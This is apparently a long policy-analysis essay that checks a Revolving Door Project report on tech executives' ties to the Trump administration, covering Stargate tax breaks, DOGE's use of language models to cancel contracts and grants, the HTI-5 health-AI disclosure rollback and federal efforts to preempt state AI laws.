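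Most American public support for this site is local. In November 2026 Pike County (2026) published proposed terms that would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, SB Energy would pay schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 data centers, or about $92 million a year once they are running, plus $120 million in early payments. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how much tax the buildings would otherwise owe. Residents near other Stargate sites have similar worries. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) mentions billions in tax abatements and doubts about how many permanent jobs will follow. The companies expect about 2,500 permanent jobs in Pike County.

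The federal government does lend large sums to the electricity industry. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* describes a $26.5 billion loan package for Georgia Power and Alabama Power as part of the department's support for data centers. But the two companies also serve millions of households and have to repay the loans, and none of the eight Stargate sites is in Georgia or Alabama.

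The Revolving Door Project faults leaders for the "hundreds of billions poured into AI investment", but most of the Stargate portion is money that companies have raised or plan to raise. Public help is worth a lot, but it consists of land, permits, diplomacy and tax breaks rather than a $500 billion payment from the Treasury.

### The argument over loan guarantees

The public could still end up paying if the government agreed to cover the companies' losses. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for ways to finance its chips, and she mentioned a government "backstop". With a federal loan guarantee, lenders charge less interest because taxpayers repay them if the borrower defaults. Friar withdrew the word within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, then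 AI czar, promised "no federal bailout for AI".

Altman answered on X that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions. He acknowledged that the company had discussed guarantees for chip factories in the United States, but considered these different because the government wants a domestic supply of chips.

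Altman's answer left out a request OpenAI had made nine days before Friar spoke. In a letter to Michael Kratsios's office, the company asked for a 35% tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI data centers, and for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of equipment such as transformers. Altman's statement was accurate, because a tax credit is not a guarantee. But a 35% credit on a data center as expensive as Abilene could be worth more than $10 billion, and unlike a guarantee, it would cost taxpayers money even if the project succeeded.

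The Revolving Door Project could have made a strong case from this letter, but its profile of Altman mentions neither the letter nor the dispute. The profile quotes a report on how bailouts damage public trust, although OpenAI has not received one. It also quotes a software engineer who predicted a bailout in response to reports that Altman had urged the administration to take a stake of 1% to 5% in OpenAI.

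A stake would not oblige the government to cover the company's debts, and the government made no such promise when it took about 10% of Intel in August 2025. But a government that owns part of a company has a reason to keep it in business and to regulate it leniently. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Altman's 2025 statement that governments should not pick winners.

OpenAI eventually found a private backer. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that Nvidia is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts of the Ohio campus. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover a loss of up to $105 billion. Nvidia's shareholders are therefore bearing a risk that might have fallen on taxpayers. But Nvidia also sells the chips that will fill the buildings, so if OpenAI failed,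 Nvidia would lose a major customer and have to honor the guarantee at the same time. A government would feel the most pressure to step in during a collapse on that scale, despite what Sacks promised.

### Altman's gifts and the Pentagon agreement

Altman used to criticize Trump harshly, and in a 2016 blog post he compared Trump's rise to Germany in the 1930s. On 22 January 2025, the day after the Stargate announcement, he wrote that watching Trump more carefully had changed his view and that he wished he had done more of his own thinking. The Revolving Door Project leaves this out too, although the timing would have helped its argument. Altman may have meant what he wrote, but he also runs a company that needs permits, electricity and export licenses, and he would have had good reason to be on friendly terms with any president.

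Altman promised $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund in December 2024. The money paid for ceremonies after Trump had won, so it did not help elect him. Amazon and Meta gave the same amount, and the fund raised more than $200 million. At most, the donation bought Altman some goodwill, and not much more than his competitors got for theirs.

The $5 million gift to MAGA Inc. is more serious because it went to a super PAC that works to keep Trump's allies in office. The Revolving Door Project correctly attributes it to Tools for Humanity, which Altman co-founded and chairs. The company scans people's irises to prove that they are human and has its own cryptocurrency, so it has an interest in how Washington regulates crypto. It is fair to connect the gift to Altman, but the gift doesn't show what OpenAI wanted.

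OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon looks worse for Altman. In February 2026, after the government banned Anthropic's products in a dispute about limits on military use, he announced that OpenAI would supply models for classified systems. He said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, but critics doubted that the wording was strong enough. Within days he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would add clearer language on surveillance of Americans.

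OpenAI had already won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, before that dispute, and Anthropic, Google and xAI received contracts with the same ceiling a month later. The public evidence shows that OpenAI took advantage of a competitor's trouble, but it does not connect the agreement to Altman's donations.

### Ellison, TikTok and federal contracts

Ellison's ties to Trump go back to at least 2020, when he let the campaign hold a fundraiser at his California estate, though he reportedly did not attend. After Trump lost that year's election, Ellison joined a call on which Republicans and activists discussed how to contest the result. The Washington Post revealed the call in 2022, using court documents, but what Ellison said on it is not public. Clarke calls him a longtime Republican donor and Trump supporter but lists no donation from him to Trump. Ellison has given tens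 of millions of dollars to groups supporting Marco Rubio and Tim Scott, both of whom ran against Trump for the Republican nomination.

Oracle's stake in TikTok is the clearest case of a benefit that Trump had the power to grant. Under the 2024 TikTok law that Helberg promoted, the president decided whether a sale by ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, was sufficient to avoid a ban. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, then approved a deal that gave Oracle, MGX and the investment firm Silver Lake 15% each. Oracle also got a board seat and responsibility for the security of the app's data and algorithm. Vice President JD Vance valued the business at $14 billion, which many analysts thought was low. At that valuation, Oracle's share would be worth about $2.1 billion.

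Trump had said at the Stargate announcement that he would like Ellison to buy TikTok. But Oracle was an obvious candidate anyway, because it had stored TikTok's American data since 2022. Clarke suggests that the lobbyist Jeff Miller, who represented both Oracle and ByteDance, "may have been especially influential". But Clarke doesn't describe anything Miller did, so Trump's statement is better evidence of favoritism.

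Clarke also blames Ellison for the work of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that includes Oracle. The coalition funneled $700,000 through a nonprofit to pay for messages praising data centers while Virginia legislators considered stricter rules. The campaign was an industry effort to shape public opinion, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also members, and Clarke does not show that Oracle chose the campaign or paid for much of it.

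Clarke doesn't mention Oracle's federal contracts, which is surprising because the Revolving Door Project follows money between government and business. Oracle has supplied the government since the 1970s, when the CIA was its first customer. In 2022 the Pentagon chose it, along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, to compete for up to $9 billion in cloud computing work.

Oracle's largest problem is at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the department hired the health software company Cerner for about $10 billion to replace its patient records system. Oracle bought Cerner in 2022. The department's inspector general linked the new system to harm to patients, and the department stopped introducing it at more hospitals in 2023. In December 2024, while Biden was still president, the department announced that it would resume in mid-2026 at four sites in Michigan.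 The Trump administration added nine more sites to the plan in March 2025. This contract is more relevant than Stargate to concerns about wasted public money, though it has little to do with AI.

### Ellison on surveillance and unified data

Ellison made his best-known remark about AI in September 2024, before Trump returned to office. At a meeting with financial analysts, he described police body cameras that Oracle had developed. The cameras would record all the time, even when officers asked for privacy, but nobody could watch that private footage without a court order. AI would review the video and report problems. Ellison said this would put the police on their "best behavior". He then said the same of citizens, because "we're constantly recording and reporting everything that's going on".

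Ellison was mainly talking about supervising the police, which many civil rights groups have wanted for years. Quoting only the second part of his remark makes it sound like a plan for spying on the public. But the context does not make the remark harmless, because he extended the idea to everyone else without being asked, presented it as an advantage, and mentioned cameras on cars and drones as further sources of video. He was also speaking to investors about products his company hoped to sell.

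In a conversation with the former British prime minister Tony Blair in Dubai in February 2025, Ellison argued that a country should move all its data, including health records and people's genomes, into a single platform that an AI model could use. He expected this to improve medical care and reduce fraud. He was advising governments in general and named Britain's National Health Service as an example of valuable but scattered records. Ellison's foundation gives large donations to Blair's institute. Oracle sells databases, so any government that took the advice would be a potential customer.

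The Trump administration at first cut back on police cameras. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that required federal officers to wear body cameras, and the Drug Enforcement Administration later ended its program. In February 2026, after federal agents shot and killed two American citizens in Minneapolis, the Department of Homeland Security said it would give cameras to its officers there and then across the country as money allowed. The government has expanded surveillance in other ways, such as a phone app that lets immigration agents identify people by their faces. The app is closer to what Ellison's critics fear, but it isn't his system, and agents use it on the public rather than on themselves.

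The administration has done more to combine data. In March 2025, five weeks after Ellison spoke in Dubai, Trump ordered agencies to share unclassified records with each other and to seek data from state programs that receive federal money. The order's stated aim was to find waste and fraud. Officials, including Antonio Gracias's task force at DOGE, have also used shared records for immigration enforcement. Judges have blocked some of the transfers.

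This policy resembles Ellison's idea, but he probably did not cause it. DOGE staff were already demanding access to agencies' databases in January, before he spoke. The order gives officials access to records, whereas Ellison wanted a single store of data for an AI model. The closest match to his idea is the Genesis Mission, which Oracle has agreed to join, but that program is for scientific research, not for combining citizens' medical or tax records.

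## Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen: associates in federal agencies

Elon Musk came closer than Larry Ellison to combining the government's data because, as head of DOGE, he had staff inside the agencies that held it. Marc Andreessen helped recruit some of those staff. The Revolving Door Project accuses both men of shaping the government through the people they brought into it, so the charges depend on what those people did there.

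### What DOGE did with AI

The Revolving Door Project's profile of Musk lists several uses of AI by DOGE. It describes each in a sentence or less and mentions no audit or court ruling on any of them. The best documented use was at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a program to find contracts the department could cancel. The program sent each contract to a language model, which labeled the contract "munchable" if it seemed unrelated to direct patient care or if the department's own staff could do the work.

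Reporters later obtained the code, which explains some of the mistakes. The model received only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and it had no information about what the department's staff could do. It also got prices wrong, valuing more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth about $35,000. The program flagged over 2,000 contracts, and the department cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Lavingia admitted that the program made errors and said nobody should simply do what it recommended. He also said people checked the list, so it is hard to know how many cancellations resulted from the model's errors.

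Christopher Sweet, an undergraduate on leave from the University of Chicago, used AI at the Department of Housing and Urban Development to look for rules that went further than the law required. This produced a spreadsheet of about 1,000 rows with suggested new wording, and staff had to justify any objections. By July 2025 DOGE had a "deregulation decision tool" meant to find 100,000 federal regulations to eliminate, according to a presentation obtained by The Washington Post. A housing official told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places. The White House replied that it had not approved any single plan.

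To repeal a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final decision, which gives outsiders a chance to catch errors. Grants have less protection because an agency can cancel one with a letter.

That happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities, a case missing from Musk's profile. DOGE staff gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether each one related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to court filings, ChatGPT flagged a grant for a documentary about Jewish women who did slave labor during the Holocaust. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. In July 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to members of the Authors Guild, finding that the government had probably punished them for their viewpoints.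 She objected to the political test, and her objection would have applied equally if DOGE's staff had read every grant themselves. But ChatGPT let a few people with no expertise in the humanities apply that test to a very large number of grants.

The profile is least reliable on federal workers' email. The Revolving Door Project writes that DOGE affiliates at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, used Meta's Llama model to search this email for "disloyalty". The claim seems to combine two news stories. Wired reported that DOGE affiliates used Llama to sort replies to the administration's offer of paid resignation. Reuters reported that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had heard that Musk's team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The EPA said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE,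 which didn't quite answer the allegation. Searching for disloyalty would be a serious abuse, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that DOGE sorted replies to the resignation offer.

### DOGE's people and data after May 2025

Musk left in May 2025, and in November OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said DOGE no longer existed as a central organization. Some of its staff found other jobs in government. According to ProPublica, Joshua Fox, a lawyer at DOGE until June 2025, later became an associate counsel to the president.

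James Burnham, DOGE's lead lawyer until June 2025, was general counsel of Musk's xAI by 19 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's xAI Taps Former Top DOGE Lawyer as General Counsel* (2025). His name appeared on a press release about a 500-megawatt data center that xAI planned to build in Saudi Arabia. The Revolving Door Project exists to track moves like this, and Burnham's would have been a better entry in Musk's profile than the fact that X has one lobbyist in Mississippi.

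Salvaggio (2025), writing for Tech Policy Press days after Musk left, argued that he had already built his "ideological project" into the government's technical systems. The deregulation tool shows that some of the work continued without him. DOGE also kept much of its access to data. On 6 June 2025 the Supreme Court let its staff use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. Three days later Judge Denise Cote found that OPM had probably broken privacy law by opening its personnel records to DOGE. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

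These findings support the Revolving Door Project's complaint that DOGE undermined data security. The group also suggests that combining databases created an opportunity to give private information to AI models. That was a reasonable worry because Musk owned an AI company, xAI, but the group doesn't identify any federal records that reached it.

### Grok in the federal government

The group lists three federal deals for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The first is with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies and software for other agencies. The deal covers the whole government, and the price GSA announced in September 2025 was 42 cents per agency for 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year. The companies earn practically nothing at these prices, and presumably hope that agencies will pay much more once their staff depend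 on the chatbots.

The Pentagon contract could be worth far more, up to $200 million, the same ceiling as OpenAI's. The Pentagon later added Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which also offers models from Google and OpenAI.

xAI's main competitors got similar deals, so its contracts alone are weak evidence of favoritism, but the way it got them is more suspicious. Glenn Parham, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, told NBC News that xAI was not under consideration when he left in March 2025. In early July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler, and the Pentagon announced its contract with xAI within a week. GSA dropped xAI from its plans after the messages, but according to Wired, a GSA official later told staff to restore Grok "ASAP" on the White House's instructions.

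However, Musk had left the government by then and had publicly quarreled with Trump in June, so it is hard to attribute these decisions to his time at DOGE. The White House may also have wanted as many American suppliers as possible.

The clearer conflict of interest involves SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, as Clarke notes in the profile of Antonio Gracias. According to *130 Days of Elon Musk*, a report by Senator Warren's office, while Musk was a federal official the Federal Aviation Administration began leasing equipment for SpaceX's Starlink internet service and reportedly considered cancelling a $2.4 billion contract with Verizon and giving the work to SpaceX. None of this was about AI, but the contract would have been worth 12 times the maximum value of xAI's Pentagon deal.

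### Andreessen's four associates

Andreessen began helping to staff the administration before Trump took office. According to the Revolving Door Project's older profile of him, in *Oligarchs and the Trump Admin* (2026), he helped interview and recruit candidates as DOGE's "unpaid intern". Pringle (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*, reports that he also met candidates for other government jobs. Andreessen estimated that he had spent "maybe half" his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, in the five weeks after the election, and said he was not "in the middle of all the decision-making".

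The Information joked that one could practically call Trump's administration "the Andreessen Horowitz administration". Its chart of more than two dozen technology figures around Trump included four current or former partners at the firm, though one was Andreessen himself. The Revolving Door Project names a slightly different group.

| Person | Connection to a16z | Federal post | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
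| Sriram Krishnan | General partner for four years | Senior White House adviser on AI | 2025 to June 2026 |
| Scott Kupor | Managing partner for over 16 years | Director of OPM | Since July 2025 |
| Peter Bowman-Davis | Former engineering fellow | Acting chief AI officer, Department of Health and Human Services | Left for OpenAI in March 2026 |
| Greg Hogan | Former vice president at comma.ai, which a16z backed | Chief information officer, OPM; later a technology post at GSA | January to September 2025; since April 2026 |

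Krishnan had the most direct influence on AI policy. Fortune (2025) credits him and Sacks with producing the AI Action Plan, though several other people are also credited with writing it. While Krishnan was helping to write the plan, the White House also received recommendations for it from a16z, where he had recently been a partner. Sacks says Krishnan has continued to advise the White House from outside since leaving his post.

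Kupor has the most senior position, but it concerns personnel. The Revolving Door Project writes that OPM "worked in tandem with DOGE to shrink the federal workforce", but Kupor took over only in July 2025, after the resignation offer and the mass firings of new employees. In August he ended Musk's requirement that federal workers submit a weekly list of five accomplishments. A better argument against him is that he helped launch the Tech Force, the revolving-door program that Kratsios led.

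Hogan was OPM's chief information officer when the agency gave DOGE the access that Judge Cote objected to, and he approved the privacy assessment for the system that the administration used to email the entire federal workforce. These are important decisions, but he is a weak example of Andreessen's influence because he never worked for a16z. His former employer, comma.ai, makes driver-assistance software and is one of hundreds of companies a16z has invested in. Hogan's record fits better in a profile of Musk because he gave DOGE access. He now runs Login.gov, which people use to sign in to government websites.

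The group does not mention any decision Bowman-Davis made at the health department. His later move to OpenAI, in which a16z has a stake, is fair to report, but it is not evidence of what he did in government.

### What a16z owns and what it spends on lobbying

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has invested in at least 142 AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI, and put about 40% of its new capital in 2026 into AI, according to the Revolving Door Project. Its AI infrastructure team has about $3 billion to invest. In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), the firm told the government that its funds hold stakes in "numerous AI development firms". Because its investments are so broad, a16z can profit from almost any policy that increases spending on AI.

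From 2023 to 2025, a16z spent $6.24 million on federal lobbying. That is about $2.1 million a year, less than a fifth of what Oracle spends. Its spending has been rising, and reached $660,000 in the first three months of 2026. The group separately lists at least $1.76 million in payments to five outside firms, but a company's own total normally includes such payments, so the $6.24 million probably already counts them. These figures cover lobbying on cryptocurrency and other subjects as well as AI, and exclude a16z's much larger spending on elections.

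### HTI-5, the rule on health software

The group's most specific attempt to link this lobbying to a federal decision concerns electronic health records, the software hospitals and doctors use to keep patients' files. Much of this software includes predictive tools. One common type warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A hospital considering such a tool needs to know how often it is right and whether its developer tested it on patients similar to the hospital's own.

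In December 2023 the Biden administration issued HTI-1, a rule that gave hospitals a right to this information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) called the requirements the first of their kind. They applied to software certified by the department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals. From January 2025, its makers had to disclose 31 "source attributes" of each predictive tool they supplied, including who funded the tool, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performed. They also had to manage the tool's risks. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft rule.

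In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule called HTI-5 that would drop both requirements. The Revolving Door Project points out that a16z had lobbied the health department during the previous three years. It also cites Casey Ross, a reporter at the health news site STAT, who described the proposal as one way Trump was keeping his promises to his backers in the technology industry.

ONC gave its own reasons in the Federal Register (2025). Software makers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at it. The Biden administration had estimated that better sepsis tools could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but ONC saw no sign of such benefits. Software makers also complained that the rules were unfair because many other companies selling health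 AI did not have to follow them. Finally, ONC cited Trump's January 2025 order to review regulations that hold back American AI.

The argument about fairness is strong, although ONC could also have addressed the unfairness by asking for wider legal powers. The argument about evidence is weaker, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year and hospitals rarely publish their reasons for choosing software. There was also some evidence that the information was useful. In its comments to the White House on the AI Action Plan, UC San Diego wrote that it had found the source attributes "helpful in screening and evaluating models". Those comments were due in March 2025, nine months before ONC made its proposal.

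The California Attorney General (2026) also objected, calling transparency "the building block for accountability". Most commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some argued that the information was always mainly for the hospital staff who choose software and check that it is safe, rather than for a doctor on a night shift.

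ONC went ahead anyway. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification requirements, but the final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removed only 14. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) calls this a significant retreat. But ONC kept the proposed AI changes, so the duties to disclose information and manage risks will end on 28 December 2026. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, only part of which comes from the AI changes. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, although a small rural hospital will have less bargaining power than a large chain.

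Another health department program, a Medicare pilot in six states, shows why someone should check these tools. Companies in the pilot use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. HTI-1 would not have covered this system. The figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

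### Whether a16z was behind the rule

The health department loosened its rules on AI after a16z had access to the department, but this does not show that a16z asked for the change. The closest match in the lobbying records is at least $40,000 that a16z paid the firm McDermott for work on the broad topics of AI in health care, drug and device approval, and insurance payments.

The EHR Association, which represents makers of health record software, is a much more likely influence on the AI proposal than a16z. It sent ONC a letter in April 2025 suggesting deregulation. In explaining the proposal, ONC cited the letter for two of its reasons and quoted a sentence from it, but did not mention a16z. After the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

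It isn't clear that a16z would gain much from HTI-5. The disclosure duties applied to companies with certified software, such as Epic, which are often the established competitors of the startups a16z invests in. A startup that sold its AI separately could avoid the duties, so HTI-5 may have removed a disadvantage for its larger rivals. But some startups would like to sell certified software themselves, and fewer requirements would help them.

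The firm generally dislikes this kind of oversight. Gizmodo quotes an op-ed by Julie Yoo, a general partner at a16z, about a coalition that wanted to set standards for health AI. Yoo wrote that big corporations could use safety as an excuse to "seize the market" and that extra reviews were "slowing down real innovation". Yoo was criticizing a voluntary private group, so the op-ed shows that a16z might have welcomed HTI-5 but does not show that it lobbied for the rule.

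An indirect influence is more plausible. Andreessen may have contributed to the general policy that ONC was following, since he and other technology investors had urged Trump to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, and ONC mentioned both the revocation and the replacement order in its proposal. But Trump had already promised during the campaign to revoke Biden's order, and ONC had first proposed the disclosure rules six months before Biden issued it.

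### Collin McCune's supposed veto

The most dramatic claim about a16z, that its lobbyist Collin McCune can veto any White House proposal on AI, has only one source, an anonymous former official. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) attributes a milder, better-supported claim to several current and former White House and congressional aides. They said a16z was regularly "the first outside call" when top officials considered a policy that could affect technology companies' AI plans, and that McCune was the person they consulted.

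Being consulted first is valuable because a lobbyist can object before anyone else has seen the idea, but a veto means that the objection always succeeds. Disproving the claim that a16z has a veto would require a proposal that the firm opposed and the White House adopted anyway. The Senate's refusal to block state AI laws in 2025 doesn't count, since a veto is a power to stop a policy, not to pass one.

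According to Semafor, it took an effort by Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks to get Trump to drop an order on frontier models in May 2026. This is some evidence against a16z having a veto, since a phone call from McCune would otherwise have been enough. It assumes that a16z opposed the order, which is likely given its general views but not certain.

An account of the White House in Statecraft, an interview series about how government works, suggests how someone could mistake influence for a veto. A former insider describes power there as "organic" and heavily dependent on who seems to know the subject, and says everyone works on very short deadlines. So a busy official might drop an idea because a trusted lobbyist disliked it, and a colleague who had worked on it could easily conclude that the lobbyist had a veto.

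McCune describes his job more modestly. On a podcast published by a16z, he said that large institutions had represented the technology industry in Washington for years, but no one had spoken specifically for "little tech", meaning startups and small developers. Startups need someone to explain how a rule would affect a company with ten employees and no lawyers. But an official who calls McCune to find out what small companies need is also talking to an investor in some of the largest, because a16z owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board.

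## Chris Lehane: the effort to limit state AI laws

Collin McCune does most of his lobbying for a16z in Washington, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has had more success in state capitals. OpenAI first asked the federal government to override state AI laws. When that effort stalled, Lehane began persuading large states to pass similar laws that OpenAI could accept. Clarke is only partly right to treat the second plan as another way to get much the same result.

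### A Democrat on the list

Lehane made his career among Democrats, so his profile shows that the Revolving Door Project doesn't reserve the "villain" label for Republicans. In the Clinton White House, he and Mark Fabiani handled the press during the Whitewater investigation into the Clintons' property dealings. They gave reporters huge numbers of documents instead of withholding them, and earned the nickname "Masters of Disaster". In 2015 Lehane joined Airbnb, where he fought a San Francisco ballot measure to restrict short-term rentals. He moved to crypto in 2022, later joined the board of the exchange Coinbase, and helped create Fairshake, a super PAC that opposed the industry's critics in the 2024 elections.

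Lapowsky reports in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took over global policy that August. A former employee told Lapowsky that the policy team had become "like a bulldog", attacking bills that people at the company supported. OpenAI replied that it had opposed the main bill in question, California's SB 1047, before Lehane took the policy job. Lehane also helped found Leading the Future.

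Clarke lists little under "Trump Admin Ties" beyond Lehane's White House visit in March 2025 and a meeting on AI standards at the G7 summit in June 2026, which Trump and several other AI companies also attended. Lehane's Democratic friendships probably matter more for state laws. He is a friend of Gavin Newsom, California's governor, and Newsom's former chief of staff, Ann O'Leary, is now OpenAI's vice president of global policy. O'Leary had left the governor's office years earlier, but the group normally records this kind of connection, and Clarke leaves it out.

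### From the moratorium to the executive order

On 1 July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) credit the defeat to Republican governors, pro-Trump influencers and child safety groups.

Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they wanted to put preemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *A White House Power Grab on AI Would Be a Huge Mistake*, Lee (2025) called the attempt a long shot and predicted that Trump would sign an order if it failed. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that McCune was the first outsider called about the plan and that he helped coordinate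 it with David Sacks and two Republican leaders in Congress. The attempt also failed, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

The order's text is consistent with the Revolving Door Project's claim that Sacks wrote it. It gives Sacks's post a role in all six sections that assign work to the government, and Michael Kratsios's post a role in three. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) calls Sacks the order's champion and says the order followed months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and a16z. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that some of Trump's populist supporters tried to reshape the order at the last minute and failed.

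Birnbaum and Seddiq also report that a16z helped draft the order. They rely on one unnamed person close to the White House, but there is some corroboration in the order itself, which includes an argument a16z had been promoting, that some state AI laws unlawfully regulate commerce beyond the state's borders. The White House replied that it listens to business leaders but serves only the American people.

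OpenAI wanted preemption, but it wrote in a footnote to its March 2025 proposal for the AI Action Plan that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress". The National Law Review later reported the footnote. If OpenAI was right, the order could not give it the preemption it had asked for.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, and federal agencies can override them only where Congress has given them the power. Every state AI law therefore remained in force the day after Trump signed the order. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn advised businesses to keep complying with them.

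The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead directs agencies to pressure the states. As the order required, the attorney general created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, through a Department of Justice memo of 9 January 2026 titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the money left over from a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. Agencies must also consider making other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

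The legal ground a16z favors for lawsuits against state AI laws is the Constitution's commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from it that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Most AI laws treat companies from every state alike, so a challenger would usually have to prove that the burden far outweighs the benefits. a16z's *The Evidence Gap* quotes two legal scholars who doubt that federal courts can weigh the two with any rigor, and suggests that the Commerce Department's list could supply evidence. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms, which makes the argument harder to win. Gibson Dunn thought the Justice Department's challenges were unlikely to succeed.

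Under the order, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when its own law overrides a state law that requires an AI model to alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a company can't obey both a state law that makes its chatbot mislead people and a federal ban on deception, though few states require a chatbot to say anything false. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the draft that the commission released for comment in July, about four months after the order's deadline. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026) that the agency has little power to override state laws.

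The order's plan for the Federal Communications Commission more directly threatens the state laws that OpenAI has worked on. The commission must consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules, and the laws OpenAI has worked on consist largely of disclosure rules. But Congress gave the commission authority over communications networks, and the commission would have trouble convincing a court that this authority covers AI developers.

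Finally, the order told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a law for Congress. The White House released the National Policy Framework on 20 March 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework is a recommendation and does not override state laws until Congress acts. The order barred the framework from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Those exceptions apply only to the proposal to Congress, so the task force can still challenge such laws in court.

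### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law in April 2026, when it backed a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado, as Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The Colorado law required businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, to take precautions against discrimination. Within days, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to pause the case because legislators might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The legislators then repealed the disputed provision before the FTC singled it out, Stateline noted in July.

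The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a court ruling. How much the lawsuit contributed is unclear, because the legislature had already postponed the law in 2025 amid complaints from businesses.

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification", the creation of realistic images that show people's intimate parts. Violations cost $500,000 each. The Justice Department again supported the company, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI appealed the same day. The ruling turned on delay and harm, so it settles little about whether the federal government can stop state AI laws.

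Backers of preemption in Congress now offer more in exchange for it. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to override state laws for only three years. Their draft would also write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

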